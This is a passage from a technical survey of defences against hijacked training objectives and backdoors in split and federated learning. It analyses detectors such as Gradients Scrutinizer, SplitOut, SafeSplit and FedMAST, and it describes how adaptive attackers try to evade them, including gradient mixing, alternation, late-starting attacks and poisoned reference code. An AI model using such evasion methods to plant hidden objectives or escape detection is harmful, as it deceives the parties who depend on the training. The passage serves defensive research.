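The three measures do not affect the product equally. V′ always lies between 0.76 and 1, so even complete overlap lowers the product by only about a quarter. E′ can never exceed 3, and a run passes only if the product reaches about 0.79. The gap must therefore be at least 0.19, no matter how smooth the training is or how little the ranges overlap. An honest task with a smaller gap will always cause a false alarm.

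### What Gradients Scrutinizer detected

Fu and colleagues chose the threshold and the other settings on Fashion-MNIST and used them unchanged on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The detector started at step 50 and based each decision on ten steps, so it could first report an attack at step 59. It detected ordinary hijacking at that step on all four datasets. The server's reconstructions were still useless at that point. On CIFAR-10, their mean squared error was 0.53, compared with 0.17 after the full attack.

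The paper presents these results as curves of scores and gives no true-positive or false-positive rates. The curves show that the detector can separate honest runs from hijacked ones, but not how often it would flag an honest server. The results therefore can't be compared directly with SplitGuard's, although Gradients Scrutinizer clearly has the advantage against SplitSpy, which it detected on CIFAR-10 in each of three versions.

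The detector also worked with three other forms of split learning, which involved 100 or 200 clients, and with the network divided at different layers. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 16 lowered its performance because there were fewer pairs to compare. Uneven class sizes made the similarities fluctuate more on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but reduced detection performance only on MNIST.

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), a paper about a different attack, independently tests Gradients Scrutinizer against hijacking on CIFAR-10 with another network, MobileNet. The detector stopped the attack before the reconstruction succeeded, but it ran only from iteration 450, because the model first had to learn to classify. The right starting point evidently depends on the model and the task, and a client that starts the detector too early risks stopping honest training.

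In their later paper on the detector SplitOut, Erdoğan and colleagues call both earlier tests fragile because they depend on so many hand-set values. Gradients Scrutinizer has seven in its score, plus the threshold. Its settings worked on four further datasets, which is evidence against the criticism, but all four contain images and Fu and colleagues used the same type of network throughout.

### Four attempts to evade detection

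Fu and colleagues also tested servers that know how the detector works and try to make their gradients depend on the labels. They tried four approaches:

- Mixed gradients: the server sends a weighted average of honest and hijacking gradients, with a weight of 0.8 on the honest ones.
- A label-aware discriminator: the server trains its pilot network on the agreed classification task as well, and gives the discriminator a separate output for each class.
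- Alternation: the server sends honest gradients for ten steps, then hijacking gradients for ten steps.
- A conditional discriminator: the server feeds the labels into the networks that it uses for the attack.

The detector caught all four on each of the four datasets. The table gives the mean squared error of the reconstructed CIFAR-10 images.

| Attack | Error when detected | Error without a detector |
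|---|---|---|
| Plain hijacking | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Mixed gradients | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Label-aware discriminator | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Alternation | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Conditional discriminator | 0.53 | 0.28 |

The combined score detected two attacks that some of its three measures missed. On MNIST, the gap and the overlap did not reliably distinguish the label-aware attack from honest training, and on CIFAR-10 the fitting error missed a more stable version of the hijack. Alternation was detectable mainly by its large fitting error, because the similarities changed every time the server switched.

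Mixing failed on MNIST and CelebA because the mixed gradients resembled honest ones at first but later resembled those of a hijack. Fu and colleagues explain that the classifier learns faster than the discriminator, so its gradients shrink sooner. Suppose both gradients start with length 1 and the honest one has a weight of 0.8, so they contribute 0.8 and 0.2. When the honest gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its length, the contributions are 0.08 and 0.2, and the hijack dominates.

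A fixed weight therefore makes the attack easier to detect as training continues. The blind backdoor described earlier recalculates its weights for every batch, and a hijacking server could try something similar. None of the four attacks recalculates its weights this way or adapts to the detection score. The results therefore show that the detector withstands four sensible attempts at evasion, but not that it would stop an adaptive attacker.

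### Does the label argument hold?

Fu and colleagues call the difference between honest and hijacked gradients "intrinsic" and offer a proof. They argue that honest training must produce different average gradients for different classes, or the model could not learn to separate them. The hijacker's loss contains no labels, so its average gradient should be the same for every class. Gradients for the same label should therefore be more alike than gradients for different labels in honest training, but not in hijacked training.

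The step from class averages to the gap is sound. Scale every gradient to length 1, and let mᵢ be the average for class i. If all classes are equally common, the expected gap is

G = ½ × (average of ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖² over all pairs of different classes)

For example, if two classes have averages (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), same-label pairs have an average similarity of 0.73 and different-label pairs 0.48. The gap of 0.25 is half the squared distance between the two averages, which is 0.5. The gap is zero only if all classes have the same average.

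The claim about the hijacker's gradients does not hold in general. A loss without labels can still produce different gradients for different classes, because the images differ. If the client's outputs for ships are already closer to the pilot network's outputs than its outputs for frogs are, the discriminator will send different gradients for the two classes. Averages of (0.8, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.5) would give a gap of 0.01. Such gaps seem to have been small in the experiments, but the proof does not guarantee this.

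Changing the label of a given image does, however, leave the hijacker's gradient unchanged, and SplitGuard relies on this weaker claim. It assigns the false labels at random, so a consistent difference between fake and ordinary gradients can only come from the labels. This makes SplitGuard's reasoning sounder against a server that ignores labels, but the method has to interfere with training. Gradients Scrutinizer avoids interfering by comparing different images, so it cannot fully separate the effect of a label from that of the image's content.

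The claim about honest training is closer to the truth but also has gaps. The proof assumes that each of the client's outputs moves directly against its own gradient, but training changes parameters that all the images share, and much of the separation between classes can happen in the server's layers. The proof also shows only that the class averages must differ at some point, whereas the detector requires a gap of at least 0.19. An honest model may not produce a gap that large early in training.

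### Servers that also train the agreed task

A server can make its gradients depend on the labels by keeping the agreed loss and adding its own. Erdoğan and colleagues tested SplitGuard against a server that sent the average of the two losses' gradients. Every decision rule still detected all the attacks on all four datasets. The CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence, though, because two of the rules also flagged at least three-quarters of honest runs. The attack's scores were higher than those of plain hijacking and tended to rise as the classifier improved.

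Erdoğan and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to pass the test must learn a good deal about the agreed task, which would probably weaken the attack. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) challenge this in *SIA*, reporting a hijack that reconstructs the client's data, keeps acceptable performance on the main task and fools the "state-of-the-art attack detection mechanism". The abstract does not name that mechanism, so the result does not establish that the attack fools Gradients Scrutinizer.

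The problem is more serious for backdoors, where the attacker wants the main task to succeed. The blind backdoor adds a hidden loss to the ordinary one, so most of its gradient still depends on the labels. The server-side attack that replaces one client output in each batch of 32 leaves the other 31 examples with their ordinary labels and loss. Both attacks should therefore score almost the same as honest training on label tests. These tests are suited to detecting a server that has abandoned the agreed task, which is only one form of objective poisoning.

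The three-stage backdoor of Yu and colleagues begins with honest training. Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge in the SplitOut paper that their own methods and Gradients Scrutinizer may all perform worse against attacks that start late. SplitGuard adds up gradients from the whole run, so a long honest period would dilute the evidence from a later hijack. Gradients Scrutinizer computes a new gap at every step and should react faster, but Fu and colleagues tested it only on attacks present from the start of training.

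Some servers steal data without changing the objective. The attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* trains a substitute for the client's layers from the outputs that the client already sends. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were almost as good as those of an undetected hijack, although every gradient came from the original objective. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, describe another attack by a server that follows the protocol. These attacks are not objective poisoning, but they mean that a server may still be stealing a client's data even when the gradients pass every test.

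### Tasks without classes, and language models

Both tests rely on the agreed task having labels. If the parties agreed to train an autoencoder, even honest gradients would carry no label information, and both tests would probably report an attack. Erdoğan and colleagues expect SplitGuard to work with any type of data, because the client only has to change the labels. This is plausible for tasks such as price prediction, where the client could shuffle the target values. Gradients Scrutinizer would first need a way to sort prices into groups.

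It also needs several examples of the same class in each batch. A batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs. With ten equally common classes, about 200 of those pairs share a label, but with 100 classes only about 20 do.

This is harder in language models, which usually learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Most matching pairs would involve common words and punctuation. Each gradient also reflects more than one label, because in a typical language model the output at one position in a text influences the predictions at all later positions, and its gradient combines the errors on many different tokens.

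SplitGuard might be easier to adapt, since the client could compute the loss against random tokens. A pre-trained model already predicts text well, so the client might not have to wait before testing. But *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* explains that the labels are the input text shifted by one token, so the client would have to keep them from the server. The client would also have to send the server the gradients from the random tokens. These would probably be unusually large, so the server might recognise the test.

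These are predictions, because the survey covers no work that tried either test on a language model. The survey, published in April 2026, describes SplitGuard, Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut as conventional methods whose ideas could in theory transfer. No label-based test for hijacking appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026.

Recent work on split language models has concentrated on other threats. *Gradient Mirage* (2026), which protects clients' labels during fine-tuning, assumes the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn from what it receives. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), a set of attacks for testing the privacy of such systems, includes a malicious server that manipulates its calculations to make the returned gradients reveal more, but it lists this test as using a synthetic stand-in, not a real language model.

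## Comparing a run with a profile of honest training

A training-behaviour profile records the normal features of honest training, such as the gradients it produces or the changes it makes to a model's weights. A detector compares a run with this profile and reports whatever falls outside it. Unlike the label tests, this approach does not assume that a foreign objective ignores the labels. It does need an example of honest training that the attacker has not influenced, which a defender can get from a small training run of its own, from earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), or from other participants in the same training.

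### A small honest run

With SplitOut, the detector by Erdoğan and colleagues, a split-learning client collects its own reference gradients before the real training starts. The client builds a copy of the whole network, including the layers that the server will hold, and trains it for one pass over about 1% of its data, storing the gradient from every batch. With 64 images per batch, that gives nine gradients on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The client has to know the architecture of the server's layers, but not their weights.

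During the real training, the client compares each gradient from the server with the stored ones, using a standard measure called the local outlier factor (LOF). LOF measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. For a new point p and a chosen number of neighbours k, the calculation has four steps:

1. For each stored point q, find d_k(q), the distance from q to its k-th nearest neighbour.
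2. Define the reachability distance from p to q as the larger of d_k(q) and the actual distance between p and q.
3. Average the reachability distances from p to its k nearest neighbours. The local density of p is 1 divided by this average.
4. Divide the average local density of those neighbours by the local density of p. The result is LOF(p).

A score near 1 means that the region around p is about as dense as its neighbours' regions, and a higher score means that p is more isolated. The SplitOut paper prints d_k(p) instead of d_k(q) in the second step, but it uses the scikit-learn software library, which follows the definition given here.

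Suppose each gradient is a single number, the stored gradients are 0, 1 and 2, and k = 2. The local densities of the stored gradients are 0.67, 0.5 and 0.67. The table shows the scores of three new gradients, each with 1 and 2 as its nearest neighbours.

| New gradient | Average reachability distance | Local density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.29 | 2.04 |

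The gradient at 3 lies just outside the stored range and scores slightly above 1. An honest gradient could easily land there, so SplitOut reports an attack only when most of the last ten gradients are outliers.

Erdoğan and colleagues set k to one less than the number of stored gradients, as in the example. The neighbourhood then includes nearly the whole profile, so the measure is less local than its name suggests. In effect, it compares how far a new gradient is from the honest gradients with how far those are from each other.

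Distance-based methods often fail on vectors with very many entries, because the nearest and farthest points end up almost equally far away. Erdoğan and colleagues found that this did not happen on CIFAR-10, where honest gradients lay close together, while hijacking gradients were far from the honest ones and even farther from each other. This finding applies to existing attacks, all of which train the client's layers to imitate the attacker's network. An attack that worked differently might not scatter its gradients in this way.

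### What SplitOut detected

Erdoğan and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times and looked at the first pass through the data. They got the same detection rates for the feature-space hijacking attack, the shadow-model backdoor and SplitSpy. The table groups these three as plain attacks. They also tested a server that averaged the honest loss and the hijacking loss. Detection times are fractions of the first pass.

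| Dataset | Plain attacks: detected | Time | Averaged losses: detected | Time | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 1.1% | 98% | 2.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.3% | 98% | 2.6% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 6.4% | 14% |

SplitOut caught the plain attacks after ten batches, the earliest point its rule allows. Ten batches are 1.1% of a pass through MNIST and 1.3% of one through CIFAR, and the server's reconstructions were still poor at that point. SplitOut also caught SplitSpy, which had fooled SplitGuard but was not designed to fool SplitOut.

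The paper's abstract describes the false-positive rates as "almost-zero", which fits three of the datasets. On CIFAR-100, however, the client would have accused one honest server in seven, a serious problem if attacks are rare. A large enough profile removes these false alarms. The CIFAR-100 false-positive rate rose from 14% with 1% of the client's data to 41% with 10%, then fell to 14% with 25% and zero with 50% or more, though the paper's text mentions only the decline.

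A client that trains the whole network on half of its data does much of the computing that split learning was supposed to spare it. Erdoğan and colleagues reply that institutions such as hospitals and universities may have enough computing power and use split learning mainly because they cannot share their data. On a larger set of handwritten digits, three batches were enough to catch every attack without a false alarm in 50 runs.

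The good results also depend on using LOF. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the honest gradients, flagged every honest run on CIFAR-10 when the profile used half of the client's data or less.

### When the profile does not fit

A client may not know which network the server is running. To test SplitOut under this condition, Erdoğan and colleagues gave the client a copy with four blocks of layers and about 1.8 million parameters, while the actual network had six blocks and 3.3 million. SplitOut still detected every attack in 50 runs per dataset, and it raised no false alarms on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. But with a profile from 1% of the data, it also flagged every honest run on both CIFAR datasets. With 75%, the false-positive rates fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

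Late attacks cause a similar problem, because honest gradients change as the model learns. The researchers tested a hijack that began in the second pass through the data, using profiles from the first or second pass of the client's own run. Each entry gives the share of attacks detected, followed by the share of honest runs flagged.

| Client data in the profile | First-pass profile | Second-pass profile |
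|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% / 100% | 96% / 0% |
| 10% | 100% / 100% | 68% / 0% |
| 25% | 100% / 68% | 44% / 0% |
| 50% | 100% / 0% | 38% / 0% |
| 100% | 78% / 0% | 24% / 0% |

A small first-pass profile makes all later training look abnormal, while a large one contains so much variation that many attacks fit inside it. Two of the settings work well, but they are very different, and a client would have to choose one without knowing when an attack might begin. The experiments did not cover attacks that start after the second pass.

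SplitOut also has trouble detecting servers that keep the agreed task but add a small one of their own. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025) describes a server that adds a watermark, a hidden mark that can later identify the model. The paper tests this server against a version of SplitOut that reports an attack when more than 128 of 256 gradients are outliers. When the watermark's loss had a weight of 0.01 or 0.1, the number of outliers stayed within the range seen in clean training. Even at a weight of 1, it peaked at around 40.

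The watermark's designers wanted it to go unnoticed and had to adapt SplitOut to a different form of split learning, but the result fits the pattern in the hijacking experiments. On all four datasets, SplitOut took longer to detect the server that averaged two losses, giving the attack half of the total weight, than to detect the plain attacks, though only slightly longer on MNIST. A blind backdoor, which leaves the main task intact, would probably resemble the watermark more than the hijack.

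### Earlier checkpoints

SafeSplit, by Rieger and colleagues, protects the server against dishonest clients in label-protected split learning. After each client's turn, the server saves its own layers and compares the newest checkpoint with the previous ones. It keeps one checkpoint per client, so with ten clients the history covers the last ten turns. The server relies on this history because it cannot easily simulate an honest run without the data and the client's layers. It also cannot compare clients from a common starting model, because they train one after another.

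SafeSplit gives each checkpoint two scores. For the frequency score, the server takes the change in its weights during a client's turn, B_t − B_(t−1), and applies the discrete cosine transform, which splits the change into patterns that vary slowly or quickly across the weight matrix. SafeSplit keeps the slow patterns, because earlier research found that a network changes mainly in these when it learns something new. The score is the sum of the distances from this change to the most similar changes in the history, using just enough of them to form a majority.

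The rotational score uses the angle between the weights of two checkpoints,

θ = arccos(B_t · B_(t−1) / (‖B_t‖ ‖B_(t−1)‖))

and measures how quickly such angles change from turn to turn. Multiplying all of the weights by the same number would leave the angle unchanged, so an attacker cannot lower this score simply by rescaling them. Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to raise both scores, because it has to overturn correct answers that the model has already learned.

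With ten clients, the server keeps the six checkpoints with the lowest frequency scores and the six with the lowest rotational scores. If the newest checkpoint is in both groups, training continues from it. Otherwise, the server goes back to the most recent checkpoint that is in both, and the next client starts from that checkpoint and the matching client layers. The rejected client can take part again in its next turn.

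This rule always rejects some checkpoints, even if every client is honest. Suppose four clients each take a turn, and their changes reduce to the numbers 1.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 3.0. Each change's score is the sum of its distances to the other three, so the scores are 2.3, 2.1, 2.1 and 5.7. The server keeps the three checkpoints with the lowest scores and rejects the fourth. If the last change had been 1.4, the scores would have been 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the server would still have rejected it.

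Rieger and colleagues write that an honest checkpoint falls outside the majority only occasionally, but do not give a false-positive rate. With ten clients, two of them malicious, each score must exclude at least two honest checkpoints. Excluding honest checkpoints lowers accuracy. After 50 rounds without an attack, a CIFAR-10 model reached 66.6% accuracy with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

The defence itself worked very well. In the main experiments, two of the ten clients were malicious.

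| Dataset and trigger | Attack success rate, without → with SafeSplit | Clean accuracy, without → with SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cars against a striped background | 59.3% → 0.0% | 66.6% → 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, coloured rectangle | 100.0% → 0.3% | 66.6% → 66.4% |
| MNIST, white rectangle | 86.2% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white rectangle | 79.8% → 3.4% | 83.0% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, coloured rectangle | 93.3% → 0.1% | 76.8% → 76.5% |
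| Traffic signs, coloured rectangle | 30.0% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 63.7% |

The attack success rate also stayed at zero when the share of malicious clients rose to 40%. SafeSplit needs an honest majority, because attackers who outnumbered the honest clients would define what counts as normal.

Rieger and colleagues then tested attackers who knew the defence. These clients trained on

α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly loss)

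where the classification loss includes the backdoor and the anomaly loss measures how suspicious the update would look to the server. One version penalised the rotational distance from a reference model. With α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, this attack succeeded 62%, 60% and 51% of the time without a defence, and never with SafeSplit. Penalties on the frequency distance, on both distances together and on the ordinary distance between the weights failed too. The researchers even let some attackers use the server's actual weights as the reference, which a real client could not see.

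Another attacker tried to put the backdoor only in the client's last layers, which SafeSplit does not inspect. That attack failed even without a defence, so it provides little evidence about SafeSplit.

These are stronger tests than most detectors in this field have faced, but the attackers did not try to exploit the history. The gap between malicious and honest scores was widest while the model was still learning and narrowed as its accuracy levelled off. Rieger and colleagues recommend stopping training at that point. An attacker who waited until then would have a better chance of going undetected, but none of the adaptive attacks waited.

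A poisoned starting checkpoint could be worse. SafeSplit looks for the large change that plants a backdoor, and no such change is needed if the initial weights already contain one. Every later checkpoint then looks normal compared with the ones before it. Honest training might weaken the backdoor over time, but nothing would cause SafeSplit to report it. An attacker could also attack in the first round, when the history is too short to show what most clients do.

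### How a federated client trains on its own loss

In federated learning, the clients in a round can serve as references for each other because they all start from the same global model. Each client returns an update, which is the difference between its new weights and the weights it received, and the server adds the average update to the global model.

The server never sees a client's loss, so a dishonest client can add a backdoor objective to the agreed loss. It can keep its update looking normal by using the same combined loss as the adaptive attackers in SafeSplit. Rieger and colleagues credit that loss to earlier federated learning work by Bagdasaryan and others.

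Averaging weakens an attack, so the attacker may also enlarge its update. Suppose ten clients take part, the global model has a single weight of 0, and the nine honest updates are close to 0 because training has almost finished. An attacker who wants the weight to become 0.5 has to send an update of about 5, because averaging divides it by ten. An update that large is easy to spot. The constrain-and-scale attack combines a penalty on suspicious updates during training with a limited enlargement afterwards.

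### Comparing clients within a round

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) presents AlignIns, which compares the directions of the updates that arrive in the same round. It computes two numbers for each update. The first is the cosine similarity between the update and the current global model. The second is the fraction of the update's largest 30% of entries that have the same sign as most clients' entries in those positions. The server rejects an update if either number is more than one standard deviation from the median.

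Values that are too high are as suspicious as ones that are too low. Xu and colleagues tested attackers who copied the majority's signs everywhere. These attackers stood out because their agreement with the majority was exactly 1, which no honest client reaches.

With CIFAR-10 split unevenly among 20 clients, four of them malicious, AlignIns reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 53.6% to 1.8%. But its limit of one standard deviation is strict. If the two numbers tested were independent and normally distributed, 53% of honest updates would fail at least one test.

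*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports similar rates for AlignIns against three newer or stronger attacks. AlignIns rejected 52% to 65% of honest updates, and the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. AlignIns accepted 54% of malicious updates and only 35% of honest ones when tested against LGA, an attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest directions.

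One of these comparisons is unfair to AlignIns, whose mathematical guarantee assumes that fewer than a third of clients are malicious. In the test of DBA, which divides a trigger among several clients, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious. Xu and colleagues had reported success rates of about 1% to 2% for the same attack when 20% of clients were malicious.

### Adding a history across rounds

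Subramanian and colleagues propose a detector of their own, FedMAST, which also compares clients with past rounds. It describes every update by 22 features, such as its overall size, its direction and how much of the change lies in the last layer. It then converts each feature x into a deviation from the other clients in the round:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. A few extreme values have little effect on the median or the MAD. If five updates have sizes of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1. The largest update then has a z of about 12, and the smallest has a z of about −1.3.

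FedMAST combines these deviations into three scores. The first measures large deviations within the round, the second compares deviations with a history of accepted updates, and the third combines the deviations of pairs of features that are hard to disguise together. For example, an attacker who makes an update's direction look normal may distort the structure of its last layer. For a pair with deviations a and b, the third score is √(a² + b²), so two deviations of 2.5 give about 3.5. The server normally rejects an update that exceeds the threshold on at least two of the three scores.

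A separate test tracks whether each client's changes to the middle and later layers are concentrated in a few directions or spread across many. It keeps a running average of this measure for each client, giving the previous average 70% of the weight and the new value 30%. A small bias that always has the same sign survives this averaging, while random variation shrinks to about 42% of its size.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and 100 clients with moderately uneven data. Ten clients took part in each of 200 rounds. FedMAST started with a history of 50 attack-free rounds. The rates below are per update, not per run.

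| Attack | How it hides | Malicious clients per round | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | Penalty, then enlargement | 1 | 3.5% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Neurotoxin | Uses weights that honest clients rarely change | 1 | 0% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| BC-Layers | Changes only the layers the backdoor needs | 1 | 0% | 15.4% | 1.0% |
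| LGA | Imitates honest directions layer by layer | 3 | 7.7% | 23.8% | 1.6% |
| 3DFed | Gives attackers different roles, including decoys | 3 | 0% | 9.8% | 1.2% |

FedMAST also accepted none of the malicious updates in the DBA experiment. Against LGA, most of the protection came from the test that follows clients over time. With that test switched off, the share of malicious updates detected while the attack was active fell from 99.7% to 29.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 1.2% to 24.1%.

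Subramanian and colleagues also built an attack for an attacker who knows which features FedMAST uses, but not its thresholds or stored history. The attack extends BC-Layers by adding noise to the other layers and blending the attacker's update with those of simulated honest clients. FedMAST rejected all of the attacker's updates. The attack did not target the running average, and the researchers leave attacks that do for future work.

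The FedMAST experiments included a run that began without an honest history, with a constrain-and-scale attacker active from the first round. FedMAST accepted the attacker's updates in the two warm-up rounds and rejected them in the other 98. It is less certain that FedMAST would recover as well from LGA, which it detects mainly through evidence that builds up over many rounds.

### Honest clients who look unusual

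Other participants are an imperfect reference because honest clients differ from one another. A hospital that treats mostly children will send different updates from one that treats mostly older people. *Coward* (2025), which proposes another detector, reports an experiment in which a malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than those of most honest clients. They did not stand out because differences in the clients' data had made the honest updates so varied.

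FedMAST's false alarms were also unevenly spread among honest clients. Across the six experiments, five clients accounted for 6.5% of all honest appearances but a third of the wrongful rejections. The server rejected 69% of their updates, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. The global model's accuracy hardly dropped, but the model would have learned little from those five clients. If their data were rare and important, the average accuracy might not show what the model had missed.

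Unusual data may not fully explain why some clients are rejected so often. In an LGA experiment with very uneven data, the five most frequently rejected clients had mixes of labels similar to everyone else's. The rule based on clients' running averages may be partly responsible. It flags the 15% of clients with the highest averages, provided these also exceed a fixed minimum, so a client whose honest updates lean slightly in the suspicious direction could stay flagged for a long time.

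*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reports false-positive rates below 10% on all its datasets, compared with 31–32% for the nearest defence that stopped attacks about as well. The method checks suspicious clients a second time, then replaces updates confirmed as malicious with scaled-down copies of updates from similar honest clients.

Comparing a client with its own past avoids some of the problem, because an unusual client may be consistently unusual. In *STAR-FL*, Tabassum and Wu (2026) keep a running average of each client's updates and measure how well the newest one agrees with it. The attackers they tested were inconsistent because they poisoned their data only in every third round. The test could miss an attacker who poisoned every round and was therefore consistent. They combine it with a comparison between clients.

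A client's history also takes time to build. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) proves that tests of individual clients are likely to fail if clients take part only occasionally. In FedMAST's main experiments, a client appeared about once every ten rounds. The test that follows clients over time needs five appearances, so it took about 50 rounds to become active for a typical client. With 10,000 clients and ten per round, it would take about 5,000 rounds. An attacker who could rejoin under a new name would start with no history each time, but Subramanian and colleagues have not yet tested this case.

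### When the reference contains the same poison

A profile can only reveal a difference between the run and its reference. This matters most for code poisoning, which none of these experiments covered. Suppose a popular library contains a blind backdoor in its loss function. A client that built its reference from a small run with the same library would record poisoned gradients as normal. Earlier checkpoints would all have been trained with the same loss, so they wouldn't provide a clean reference either. If every federated client used the library, the hidden task would be part of every update, and the updates would be consistent with each other. If only one client used a clean version, a detector might even reject that client.

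To detect code poisoning, a defender would need a reference run that uses a separately written loss function, preferably on different software. This run would not reproduce the original exactly, so the defender would still have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

If malicious code waits for the main loss to fall below a threshold, a short reference run would end before the code became active, so its profile would be honest. The real run would depart from that profile once the attack began, and the detector would have to catch a late attack. On late attacks, SplitOut with small profiles either flagged honest training or depended on having gradients from the right stage of honest training.

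## Why detectors of poisoned examples can miss a poisoned objective

Many defences described as based on gradients or training dynamics look for bad examples in a dataset. They record how a model responds to each example and remove those that stand out. Such a detector can work very well against data poisoning and still find nothing when malicious loss code creates the hidden task from clean data.

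### The spectrum of a loss history

Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), designed a detector called Telltale for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. The attacker contributes some of the examples but does not control training. The company trains a model on the collected data in the ordinary way and records the loss of every example after each pass. Telltale then processes these loss histories in four steps:

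1. It discards everything before the point where the loss on held-out data levels off.
2. It compresses the rest with a small neural network, which reduces noise.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence by the strength and timing of its slow and fast fluctuations.
4. It groups the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that treats isolated points as outliers and does not need to know the number of groups in advance.

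The Fourier transform helps to separate loss histories with the same average. Losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 have the same average as losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, but the first sequence fluctuates twice as fast.

A simple rule that flags examples with high or low losses would not be enough. Poisoned examples had lower losses than clean ones with an ordinary backdoor, but often had higher losses with a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one class. Their losses were also higher with Narcissus, an attack that adds an optimised trigger to a few images and leaves their labels correct.

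The table gives Telltale's results on CIFAR-10. The rates count examples, not training runs.

| Attack | Share of data poisoned | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| Warping | 5% | 97.3% | 0.22% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.0% | 0.61% |
| Blended trigger designed to evade detectors | 0.3% | 95.3% | 1.97% |
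| None | 0% | – | 1.24% |

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.61% in all evaluations, but the rates in the last two rows are higher. Even a rate of 0.61% matters when poison is rare. In the Narcissus experiment, Telltale found 24 of the 25 poisoned images but also flagged about 300 clean ones. On the clean dataset, it flagged about 620 images. Removing these clean images would hardly harm a model, but a company that treated every flag as evidence of an attack would accuse honest contributors.

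Telltale also works on tasks without classes. In the training data for a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, it found all of the poisoned examples and flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

### Several attacks at once

A dataset collected from the internet may contain poison from several attackers. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can learn up to seven backdoors at once while losing less than a percentage point of clean accuracy on three smaller datasets. Most existing defences failed to stop several of the attacks.

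Their own defence, BaDLoss, needs 250 examples that the defender knows to be clean. It trains a model for 30% of the usual number of passes and records the loss history sᵢ of every example i. The anomaly score is the average of

log(‖sᵢ − s_c‖ + 10⁻⁸)

over the 50 known-clean examples c whose histories are closest. BaDLoss removes the 40% of examples with the highest scores, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. An example can therefore stand out because the model learns it unusually fast or unusually slowly. Telltale ignores early training and BaDLoss uses nothing else, so poisoned examples evidently leave traces in both periods.

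| Dataset | Attacks | Clean accuracy, without → with BaDLoss | Average attack success rate, without → with BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 91.8% → 88.4% | 81.1% → 8.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 | 97.1% → 94.8% | 89.2% → 10.3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 5 | 90.9% → 85.6% | 72.8% → 19.2% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 58.0% → 54.5% | 88.6% → 15.6% |

The averages hide some failures. On Imagenette, a striped pattern still succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 57% without a defence. Results also vary between runs with the same settings. A second CIFAR-10 experiment averaged 11.4%, mainly because one attack succeeded 30% of the time instead of 6%.

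BaDLoss removes 40% of the data whether or not anyone has poisoned it, so a defender cannot use it to find out whether an attack took place. About 8% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, so it discarded at least a third of the clean ones. When removal was limited to 10% of the data, the attacks still succeeded 82% of the time on average.

On the traffic signs, BaDLoss also discarded clean images unevenly, removing 52.5% of those in the rarest classes and 25.5% of those in the most common ones. Alex and colleagues suggest that loss histories in small classes are more erratic and so look more suspicious.

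### The spread of gradients within a class

*Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead of losses. The method takes a model already trained on the suspect data and computes how the score for an example's label would change with the outputs of an internal layer. The direction of this activation gradient, which is not the gradient that the optimizer uses, reflects how the model arrives at the label.

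In a class that the attacker has targeted, the model reaches the same label by two routes, since some images really belong there and others merely carry the trigger. Their activation gradients point in different directions. To measure this, the detector starts from one known-clean example of the class and finds the example whose gradient makes the largest angle with it. The spread of the class is

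√(average of (cos aᵢ − cos bᵢ)²)

where aᵢ is the angle between the gradient of example i and that of the clean example, and bᵢ is its angle to the gradient of the farthest example. If half of the gradients point in the clean direction and the other half are at right angles to it, the spread is 1. If the halves are only 10 degrees apart, it is about 0.015.

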